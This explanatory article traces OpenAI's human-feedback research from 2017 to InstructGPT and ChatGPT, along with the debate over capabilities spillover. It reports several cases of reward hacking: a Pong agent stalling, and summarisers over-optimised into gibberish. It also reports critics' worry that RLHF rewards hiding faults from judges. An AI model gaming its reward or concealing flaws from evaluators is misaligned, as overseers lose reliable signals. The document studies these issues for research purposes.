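# Did OpenAI's safety research on human feedback speed up AI capabilities?

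## What did the safety team do, and what is disputed?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Between 2017 and 2020, safety researchers at OpenAI developed the method and applied it to language models. They saw it as a first working part of a larger plan to keep very powerful AI systems in line with what people want. OpenAI then used the method in commercial products. In January 2022, it made InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models, the default for outside developers, and that November it released the chatbot ChatGPT.

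ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into the field, and it increased an old worry about safety research. Work that makes an AI system behave better can also make it more useful, which may speed up the development of the systems that safety researchers fear. Capabilities spillover is the usual name for progress in what AI systems can do, or in how fast companies develop them, that results from safety research. Before ChatGPT existed, AI safety researchers were already arguing over whether OpenAI's work on human feedback was an example.

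### How a language model learns from people's judgments

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Developers first train it only to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a well-known example.

A base model learns a great deal, but nothing in its training marks a question as a request for an answer. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "Paris", or just as well with "What is the capital of Spain? What is the capital of Italy?", because many web pages contain such questions in quiz lists. OpenAI described GPT-3's shortcomings in similar terms in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Users could get useful work out of the model with carefully worded prompts, but OpenAI had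 trained it to predict internet text, not to safely do what the user wanted.

One remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample requests and developers train the base model further to imitate them. The method is simple and often effective. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) pointed out that the training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate poor examples along with good ones.

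In RLHF, people judge answers instead of writing them. Labelers, usually paid contractors, see several outputs for the same request and pick the best. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs by how much people would like them. The language model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

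Developers use a reward model because people can't rate every output a language model produces during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected at most 60,000 human comparisons for a task, while the language model generated two million outputs during training. The reward model scored outputs in place of the labelers, with the risk that it would learn their preferences imperfectly. Developers can also combine the two kinds of training, using written examples first and then comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

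### People and teams, 2017 to 2022

Researchers had tried training AI systems with human feedback before OpenAI did. Paul Christiano, who became the central figure in OpenAI's work on the approach, first wrote about it in 2015 and joined the company full time in 2017. He considered starting with simulated feedback, in which a program would replace the human judge, to show that a system could learn from a practical amount of feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people from the start would be more compelling.

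The project worked better than Christiano expected. OpenAI published it in June 2017 together with the safety team of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the work as a step towards safe AI systems, because a small mistake in writing down a machine's goal may cause dangerous behaviour. DeepMind (2017) gave the same reason. The tasks involved Atari games and simulated robots, but no language.

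Christiano already wanted to move to language. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford, later a lead researcher on OpenAI's GPT models. They used an LSTM, an older neural network that processes text one step at a time, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had not yet come out. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and an early version of a more ambitious method by the end of the year. He later estimated that both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

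Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He also planned to start with human feedback and then go beyond it, and he was even more convinced than Christiano that language models were the right place to study the problem. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because other OpenAI colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

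Where this work stood inside OpenAI is clear from a talk of April 2019. Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, sketched a company with three branches, for capability, safety and policy. The safety branch had four subteams:

- Reflection, to learn what people want by asking them questions;
- Clarity, to interpret what goes on inside neural networks;
- Robustness, to study what can still go wrong when the training objective is right;
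- Foresight, to study how neural networks improve with scale.

Human feedback belonged to Reflection, which was on the safety side of the organisation chart. But Irving's slides also listed natural language among the key capabilities the capability branch was pursuing. The safety researchers had chosen a domain that their colleagues wanted to advance for other reasons, and much of the later dispute stems from that overlap.

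The first language results were published in September 2019. They used GPT-2 as the base model, and the paper's eight authors included Irving, Christiano, Amodei and Radford. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, on summarising Reddit posts, came out in 2020 as a Reflection team project led by Christiano. He thinks it refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products.

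Some team members then began applying the method to OpenAI's commercial models. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which grew into a separate team. Others turned to tasks whose results people can't judge without help from AI systems. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, took over what later became the Alignment team. Amodei left around the same time and co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. An early version of InstructGPT reached customers in January 2021, a year before OpenAI made its successors the default.

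### Why safety researchers wanted it

Irving said the goal of safety work was to build AI systems that reliably do what humans want, even when humans cannot see all the consequences. Because nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of "moral" or "honest" to program into a machine, the Reflection team proposed learning such concepts from people's answers to a large number of questions.

The team did not think this would be enough. In the same talk, Irving warned that direct human feedback "might break for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). People can only reward what they can recognise as good, and once a system is better than its judges at a task, they may misjudge how good its actions are. The team proposed having AI systems help people supervise AI systems, which researchers now call scalable oversight. Irving named three versions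 of this approach.

In amplification, a person judging an answer to a hard question first asks the AI system smaller questions, then uses the replies to score the answer. Repeating this at many levels breaks a problem too large for anyone to check into pieces that a person can check. In debate, a zero-sum game, two AI agents take turns arguing for opposing answers for perhaps 20 to 100 sentences, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful thing. The hope is that a judge can spot the better argument even when they could not have found the answer themselves. Recursive reward modelling, a DeepMind proposal, uses models trained on human feedback to help people give feedback to the next, more capable model.

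All these schemes need a model that can learn from costly human judgments, and it must do so in language because people put questions, arguments and objections into words. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that humans communicate complex ideas through natural language, and described their experiments as a step towards these more scalable methods. OpenAI wrote in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a companion piece for general readers, that it wanted to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", and that feedback on language would allow training to include criteria such as "don't lie".

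Christiano also had a tactical reason for setting out to build a basic version of training on human evaluations. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought the method would be too expensive to be practical, and they saw little point in discussing its deeper flaws before a basic version existed. Whether that choice helped alignment research enough to justify the effort is a large, separate question.

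The researchers also considered the commercial side. Ziegler and colleagues called their work important "both from a capability and safety perspective." On capability, they argued that training on examples alone does not correct the mistakes a model makes once it generates its own text, and that automatic scoring formulas are poor substitutes for human judgment. Three years before ChatGPT, they singled out dialogue as a task that especially needed human feedback.

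Stiennon and colleagues put more weight on safety. They wrote that "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems" were part of their motivation, and reasoned that a false summary is easy to spot today, but stronger systems will make subtler and more dangerous errors. They openly discussed possible harms, including models trained to manipulate people's beliefs, toxic text aimed at specific people, and large-scale job losses from automation. They did not mention the possibility that the method would bring powerful AI closer, which is the harm that later critics care about most.

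### Three separate claims

People who say that OpenAI's safety research "accelerated AI" may mean that products used the research, that it sped up progress, or that it did more harm than good. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

Both sides agree that OpenAI's products used the safety team's work. OpenAI said in 2022 that InstructGPT was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product, and it cited the 2017 and 2020 papers as part of that research. The dispute is over how much of the success of InstructGPT and ChatGPT came from human feedback, and how much came from better base models, written examples, or a free and convenient chat window.

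Critics inside the AI safety community argue that the work sped up progress. They say that base models were hard to sell because they were hard to steer, that RLHF removed this obstacle, and that ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano agrees that it sped up progress somewhat, but estimates his own contribution at perhaps a few days. He thinks that imitating good examples would have worked nearly as well and that other groups would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. The disagreement is largely about how much of the same work others would have done, and how soon, which can't be settled from the record of OpenAI's actions alone.

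Whether the work did net harm depends on more than whether it sped up capabilities. Someone could accept that it did speed them up and still think the work worthwhile, because it gave alignment researchers methods and experience they could not have got otherwise. Other critics focus on what RLHF rewards, which is output that looks good to a judge. A system can look good by hiding its faults as well as by behaving well, so these critics fear that the method removes visible problems and leaves hidden ones in place. That would be harmful even if the research had not sped up capabilities.

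An OpenAI employee had estimated that about 30 of the company's researchers worked on alignment and about 100 on capabilities. In a forum discussion, one alignment researcher said he thought 30 was too high. He wrote that all of the RLHF work was "basically capabilities work" under an alignment label, and that it made alignment harder because it selected directly for deception. He suspected that the researchers had found a prestigious and well-paid kind of machine learning to do and had made up the safety case afterwards. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that people on the team took human extinction from AI seriously and had honestly weighed whether their project made it less likely.

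Christiano said he had talked with the researchers behind WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that used human feedback and looked things up on the web, while they were still considering whether the project was dangerous. He had told them he found the case for danger weak, and he believed a stronger case would probably have stopped them. The critic apologised and withdrew the accusation of bad faith, but he kept his other criticisms, including that RLHF makes alignment harder.

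The evidence that persuaded him was one participant's statement about a later project. Irving's slides, which predate both GPT-3 and any product built on the method, are firmer evidence for 2017 to 2020. Most of them cover amplification and debate, including awkward details such as how two debaters could settle a question about average human height.

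## How did the 2019 and 2020 methods work?

OpenAI's language work adapted a procedure that its safety researchers had first built with DeepMind for video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on goals that nobody knew how to write as a formula, such as having a robot scramble an egg. A person can see whether the robot has done it well, but would struggle to express that judgment as a function of the robot's sensor readings.

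Reinforcement learning normally depends on a reward function. The system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards behaviour that gets higher rewards. The 2017 systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so people judged only a small sample of the behaviour and a reward model scored the rest.

### Robots and Atari games

The agent, the system being trained, moved a simulated robot or played a game. The software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person, who chose the clip in which better things happened. The person could also call a tie or skip a pair they found too hard to judge. The reward model, which the researchers called a reward predictor, learned from these choices while the agent trained, so people kept judging new behaviour as the agent improved.

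The researchers turned choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each clip a hidden score and assumes that the bigger the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring clip. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes pick the wrong clip even when the choice is obvious. They asked people to compare clips instead of scoring them because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

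The first tests used tasks that already had a reward formula, which the researchers hid from the agent. They also blacked out the score display in the Atari games. On eight robot tasks, agents that learned from 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents that trained on the true reward. But on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents improved on most games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning, and they never got past the first level of Qbert. On the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it gets little reward to learn from, but the labelers also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

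The researchers then tried behaviours for which no reward formula existed. They taught a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to give. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers put the cost for an Atari game at about $36 for labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 for computing. The method was therefore affordable for tasks of this size, although sceptics had expected it to cost too much.

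The evidence was limited because each result with real human labels came from a single training run, and the authors themselves gave the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours. The tasks were also easy to judge, since people can usually tell from a second or two of video whether a robot is falling over.

One of the failures came up again in the language work. In some runs, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward predictor then learned only part of the goal, and the agent exploited what it missed. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

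In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained agents to imitate expert human play, then used comparisons to improve on the imitation. OpenAI later trained its summarisation models in the same order.

### The 2019 version, step by step

Ziegler and colleagues replaced the game-playing agent with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The model received a prompt and wrote a response. The researchers set it four tasks:

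- continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy way;
- continue a passage with vivid physical description;
- summarise a post from the discussion site Reddit;
- summarise a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail.

Many Reddit users end a long post with a summary labeled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers could therefore compare the model's summaries with those the users had written.

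Training began with the model writing four responses to the same prompt. A labeler from the contractor Scale AI then picked the best one. Offering four at once saved effort because the labeler read the prompt only once. In an earlier version, labelers rated each response from 1 to 10, but two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the model's writing changed. A careless labeler could also use a simple trick to pass the quality checks if most ratings were 7s and 8s.

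The researchers built the reward model from a copy of GPT-2. They replaced its last layer, which normally gives probabilities for the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The copy already had GPT-2's grasp of language, so the comparisons only had to teach it which responses people preferred. For four responses with scores r₀ to r₃, the probability that the labeler picks response b is

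P(b) = exp(r_b) / [exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)]

This extends the 2017 formula from two options to four. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss, −log P(b), where b is the response the labeler picked. The loss is close to zero when the reward model gave the labeler's choice a high probability, and it grows quickly as that probability approaches zero.

Another copy of GPT-2 became the policy, the model that writes responses and is updated during training. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO makes responses more likely if they received more reward than expected and less likely if they received less. It also limits how much one update can change the model, because a large update based on a few lucky responses can ruin it. The reward, rather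 than PPO, determines what counts as a good response. The 2017 experiments had used the algorithms A2C and TRPO instead of PPO.

The policy did not train on the reward model's score alone. Ziegler and colleagues used a modified reward, R:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives the response, and ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gives it. If the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the policy keeps the full score. If the policy makes the response much more likely than the original model did, the formula lowers the score. The log ratio averaged over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so researchers call the deduction a KL penalty. The constant β sets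 the penalty's strength. The researchers used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and adjusted it during training for the style tasks.

The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from text that a language model like GPT-2 would plausibly write. Its scores are unreliable for very different text, and a policy that trains on millions of responses will find strange text with a high score if any exists. In one test without the penalty, the researchers used an automatic measure of positive sentiment as the reward, and the policy wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" For the style tasks, labelers judged only how happy or descriptive a passage was, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. They took the idea of the penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in earlier work on sequence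 models and dialogue.

The researchers also worked out what policy perfect training would produce for a known reward r. Its probability for each response is the original model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the original model by reducing the effect of the reward.

The method worked well on style with little data. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its happy continuations to those of the original model in 88% of cases, and its descriptive ones in 86%. Training on 20,000 comparisons gave no better results. In 77% of cases, labelers also preferred the happy continuations to those of a model trained on the automatic sentiment measure, which the researchers had derived from Amazon reviews.

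### Why copied summaries beat human ones

Summaries needed far more feedback, up to 60,000 comparisons for each dataset. Following the lesson of 2017, the researchers collected comparisons throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. The resulting models, which they called "smart copiers", copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

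The summarization models skipped useless openings. On Reddit posts, the model started its summary with the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a word such as "hi" or "okay". This may not have come from the human feedback, since GPT-2 already skipped such openings before this training.

The one advantage of copying was accuracy. The authors checked 30 summaries for each dataset, and the copying model made only claims the source supported in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. That model paraphrased more and did it badly, often swapping names or joining unrelated sentences.

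Labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, a result Ziegler and colleagues called worrisome. Labelers also preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source, choosing it over the human summaries for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The baseline involved no learning, but it beat the model trained on 60,000 human judgments in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

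The researchers gave two possible reasons for the copying. The first was that the instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. That can't explain why labelers so strongly preferred copied text to summaries that people had written. The second was that the labelers hadn't judged summaries by the idea of quality that the researchers wanted the model to learn. Checking whether a summary is copied is quick, so a labeler who mainly does that can work fast. OpenAI admitted in its companion article that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own".

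Agreement rates support this explanation. On Reddit summaries, two authors chose the same response out of four 61% of the time, but an author and a labeler did so 38% of the time, according to the table in the paper's appendix. Random choice would give 25%. (The main text gives 46% for authors and labelers, but the table lists that figure for pairs of labelers.) Because data was collected continuously, some of a poor labeler's choices had often already been used to train the reward model by the time quality checks identified that person.

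The copying result matters to both sides of the dispute over what this research did. It gave safety researchers a concrete case of a model that satisfied its judges without doing what its designers wanted. It also meant that the method could not yet make a good summariser in 2019, let alone a product.

A bug introduced while reorganising the same project's code showed another risk. It reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained towards whatever scored worst. Normally that would have produced gibberish, because the KL penalty would have become a bonus for moving away from normal text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals cancelled out, so the penalty still worked. The model kept writing fluent language while it trained towards the lowest scores.

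The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only after it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that a labeler who saw a problem could halt training.

### What changed in 2020

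Stiennon and colleagues trained only on Reddit summaries and changed much of the process to address the failures of 2019. They used larger models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They first used supervised learning to train these models to imitate the TL;DRs that Reddit users had written, then trained them further with human feedback. The reward model and the policy both started from the supervised model, and the KL penalty measured how far the policy had moved from it.

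The 2020 team also collected comparisons in batches instead of continuously, a change Ziegler and colleagues had recommended after finding the running system hard to debug. In each round, they gathered comparisons, trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far, trained a policy with that reward model held fixed, and sent new summaries to the labelers for the next round. This left time to check the labelers' work before training on it.

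The biggest change was in how the researchers worked with the labelers, the people who judged the summaries. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, sent them regular feedback, and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one subset of the data and 73% over the whole training corpus. These figures are not directly comparable with the 38% from 2019 because labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four, so guessing would give 50%. Still, the researchers agreed with one another only about 77% of the time, which left little room for labelers to match their idea of a good summary more closely. The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons.

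With only two options, the loss becomes simpler. If a labeler prefers summary A to summary B, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry formula of 2017 again, and it equals the 2019 formula with two responses in place of four. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

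Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the labeler prefers A is σ(1.0), or about 0.73. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler chooses B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss is about 1.31. Training then raises B's score and lowers A's, with a larger change than after a correct prediction. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, training moves the scores toward values that best predict the labelers' choices.

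Suppose the policy writes a summary that the reward model scores at 2.0, and the log ratio is 10. The policy is then about 22,000 times as likely as the supervised model to produce that summary. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each word-piece, so in a summary of 40 word-pieces, each piece is on average about 1.3 times as likely. With β at 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the policy receives a reward of 1.5. At this setting, an increase of 20 in the log ratio cancels one extra point of score.

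The researchers again trained the model with PPO, which compares the reward for each summary with the reward expected. A part of the system called the value function estimates that expected reward. In 2020, the researchers gave the value function its own network so that learning to predict rewards would not disturb the policy, the model that wrote the summaries.

### Results on Reddit summaries

The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback beat the human-written TL;DRs 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size beat them only 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did even better.

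The 61% from 2020 is better evidence than the 96% from 2019, because it came from labelers who shared the researchers' idea of a good summary. It is still a modest achievement, because the human summaries were a line or two that Reddit users had written quickly under their own posts, and those are easier to beat than a careful editor's.

The models trained with human feedback wrote longer summaries than people had. Labelers may also have preferred them for this reason, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the preference for the models' summaries over the human ones fell by about five percentage points, but labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

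The skill also carried over from Reddit posts to news. Without any training on news, the models wrote summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles that were nearly as good as the human-written references.

The researchers also compared their reward model with ROUGE, the usual automatic measure for summaries, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. People preferred summaries optimised for the reward model to those optimised for ROUGE. This supported Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 argument about such measures.

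### Training too hard on the reward model

A reward model only approximates what people want, and Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when a policy is trained too hard against that approximation. They used an earlier version of their reward model to train a series of policies with different KL penalties. A weaker penalty let a policy move further from the supervised model to get a higher score. People then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones.

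A little optimisation improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With more optimisation, the reward model's scores kept rising while people's preference for the summaries fell, and eventually a higher score meant a worse summary.

The summaries at that extreme were bizarre. One, about a 28-year-old man who keeps putting off gymnastics, runs misspelled phrases together without a pause and ends with a plea to change some "policy". No labeler would have chosen it over a plain sentence. But the reward model had not been trained on comparisons that included text like this, so it had not learned to give it a low score.

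Optimising for ROUGE also made summaries worse beyond a certain point, so the problem was not specific to human feedback. It arises whenever training optimises heavily for a measure that only partly matches the real goal. With human feedback, the decline started later, and the KL penalty was a way to limit optimisation before it began. Later researchers studied the effect much more closely.

### What the 2020 paper left open

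Stiennon and colleagues (2020) fixed the main faults of the 2019 method. Their labelers judged the qualities the researchers wanted them to judge, collecting the data in batches made errors easier to find, and people preferred the models' summaries for better reasons than that they copied the source text. Synced (2020), a technology news site, quoted OpenAI as saying it also wanted to see whether human feedback could "help our models improve performance on useful tasks", and the results showed that it could for one task, summarization.

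Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one specialised processor running for 320 days. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own. Because of that expense, the researchers never paid people to write an equally expensive set of excellent summaries for a supervised model to imitate. Their supervised models had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, so the 61% and 43% compare training on careful judgments with training on careless examples. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of better data, and it doesn't test Christiano's later claim that imitating good examples would have worked nearly as well.

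Each model also did only one task. It couldn't explain a legal contract or write a polite refusal, and a new task would have required new comparisons and more training. The judges were contractors who applied the researchers' criteria to posts the researchers had selected, whereas customers have their own purposes and may phrase their requests badly. Until OpenAI built InstructGPT, it was unclear whether one reward model could cover thousands of different requests and whether the people making them would like the results.

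## How much of InstructGPT and ChatGPT came from this work?

With InstructGPT, OpenAI applied its summarization method to almost anything a customer might ask for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces the method with the words "Our methodology follows that of", then cites the 2019 and 2020 papers. Four of its 20 authors, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano, had worked on the 2020 paper, and Wu and Christiano had also worked on the 2019 one.

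The InstructGPT paper also credited researchers outside OpenAI who had used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story generation. The method came directly from the safety team's papers, but those papers drew on a wider field.

### What OpenAI reused and what it added

OpenAI reused most of the machinery of the summarization project but had to collect new data.

| Component | 2019 and 2020 papers | InstructGPT | Origin |
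|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | Labelers picked the best of four outputs (2019) or the better of two (2020) | Labelers ranked four to nine outputs | Inherited, with more outputs per request |
| Reward model | A copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one score | The same design, with 6 billion parameters | Inherited |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO with a KL penalty, measured from the supervised model as in 2020 | Inherited |
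| Work with labelers | Detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular checks (2020) | Detailed instructions and a shared chat room, plus a screening test | Inherited and extended |
| Written examples | Summaries by Reddit users (2020) | Labelers' answers to general requests | Inherited step, new data |
| Requests | Book passages, Reddit posts and news articles | Requests of many kinds from customers and labelers | New |
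| Updates on pretraining text | None | Mixed into PPO | New |

Customers rarely wrote plain instructions to GPT-3, so the team first had labelers write some. It hired about 40 contractors for this work through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who were good at spotting sensitive text and who ranked outputs much as the researchers did. Some of the requests they wrote were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and others were based on the uses people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which developers send requests to its models.

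The team trained a first model on the labelers' answers and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers could try it on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI notified them that it might train later models on their prompts. Most of the prompts used in the later stages of training came from the Playground.

Each stage had its own set of prompts:

- about 13,000 prompts with written answers, for supervised fine-tuning;
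- about 33,000 prompts with ranked outputs, for the reward model;
- about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, for PPO.

Customers wrote all the prompts for PPO and 80% for the reward model, but only 11% for supervised fine-tuning. The written answers were also less varied than a count of 13,000 implies, because the researchers made several training examples from the same instruction by combining it with different worked examples.

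Summarization, the only task in the 2020 project, made up 4% of the prompts for the reward model. Another 46% asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions, and 8% were chat.

Ranking several outputs at once saved a great deal of labour. A labeler who ranks four outputs settles six comparisons, and one who ranks nine settles 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore gave at least 200,000 comparisons, about three times as many as the 2020 dataset. But comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted, which means that it learned the particular examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together and averaging the loss:

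loss = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here N is the number of pairs in the ranking, r_w is the score of the output the labeler ranked higher in a pair, and r_l is the score of the other output. When the labeler ranks only two outputs, this formula is the same as the 2020 one.

In the final stage, the team trained the model to maximise this quantity:

E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

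E stands for an average. The first part is the 2019 reward with its KL penalty, averaged over the model's responses y to customers' prompts x, and π_SFT is the supervised model. The last term is new and rewards the model for continuing to give ordinary text a high probability, where z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text. The constant γ sets the weight of this term. The team added the term because PPO alone had lowered the model's scores on some standard tests.

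### How people rated InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and asked labelers to judge them on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to that model 85% of the time.

A user can also get GPT-3 to follow instructions by few-shot prompting, which means putting a few example requests and good answers before the real request. To make the comparison fairer, two of the authors each spent an hour competing to find the best introductory text for GPT-3. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the winning text 71% of the time.

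Part of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 came from supervised training on written examples. Labelers preferred the supervised model to GPT-3 with a good prompt, and preferred the model trained with PPO to both. In the 175-billion-parameter versions, they preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time. This is the paper's most direct evidence of what the reward model and reinforcement learning added, but, as in 2020, the researchers did not compare InstructGPT with a supervised model that had received as much human effort. They had also used the reward model to choose which version of the supervised model to keep, so the rankings had some influence on that model too.

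The labelers who judged the models had also produced the training data, which could have favoured InstructGPT. The researchers therefore hired a separate group who had not worked on that data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Results were also similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

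The choice of requests also mattered. FLAN and T0 were public collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. The team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and both models did slightly worse than the supervised model trained on 13,000 prompts. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues gave one reason, which was that academic collections favour tasks a program can grade, such as classification and short questions, and these made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. OpenAI had these customer requests because it was already selling access to GPT-3, not because of the 2019 and 2020 papers.

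Customers were more divided than the labelers' votes suggest. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that customers on average preferred InstructGPT to the pretrained models, but that some found its responses much less creative. OpenAI had not noticed this from public benchmarks.

This fine-tuning took little computing power compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and PPO took 60, together about 1.8% of the pretraining total. OpenAI also counted about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. A company that already had a large base model could therefore apply the method with little extra computing power, but the 1.8% figure doesn't measure how much of the product's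 value came from the method.

### The models customers used in 2022

OpenAI said in a footnote to its January 2022 announcement that it was selling customers updated versions of the models in the paper, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". It promised to describe that method later.

In late 2022, OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers, which cleared up much of the confusion. The index used the name FeedME for supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This method uses no reward model or reinforcement learning. OpenAI listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, two of its main instruction-following models, under FeedME. Only their successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO.

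| Model | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT in the 2022 paper | GPT-3 | Written answers, then a reward model and PPO |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Written answers and top-rated outputs |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Written answers and top-rated outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Written answers, then a reward model and PPO |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Written answers and conversations, then a reward model and PPO |

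Outsiders had often assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects a post that made this assumption on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and acknowledges that the post treated an attractive hypothesis as an established fact. Scale AI, one of the companies that had supplied OpenAI's labelers, gives the same account of the two later models in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

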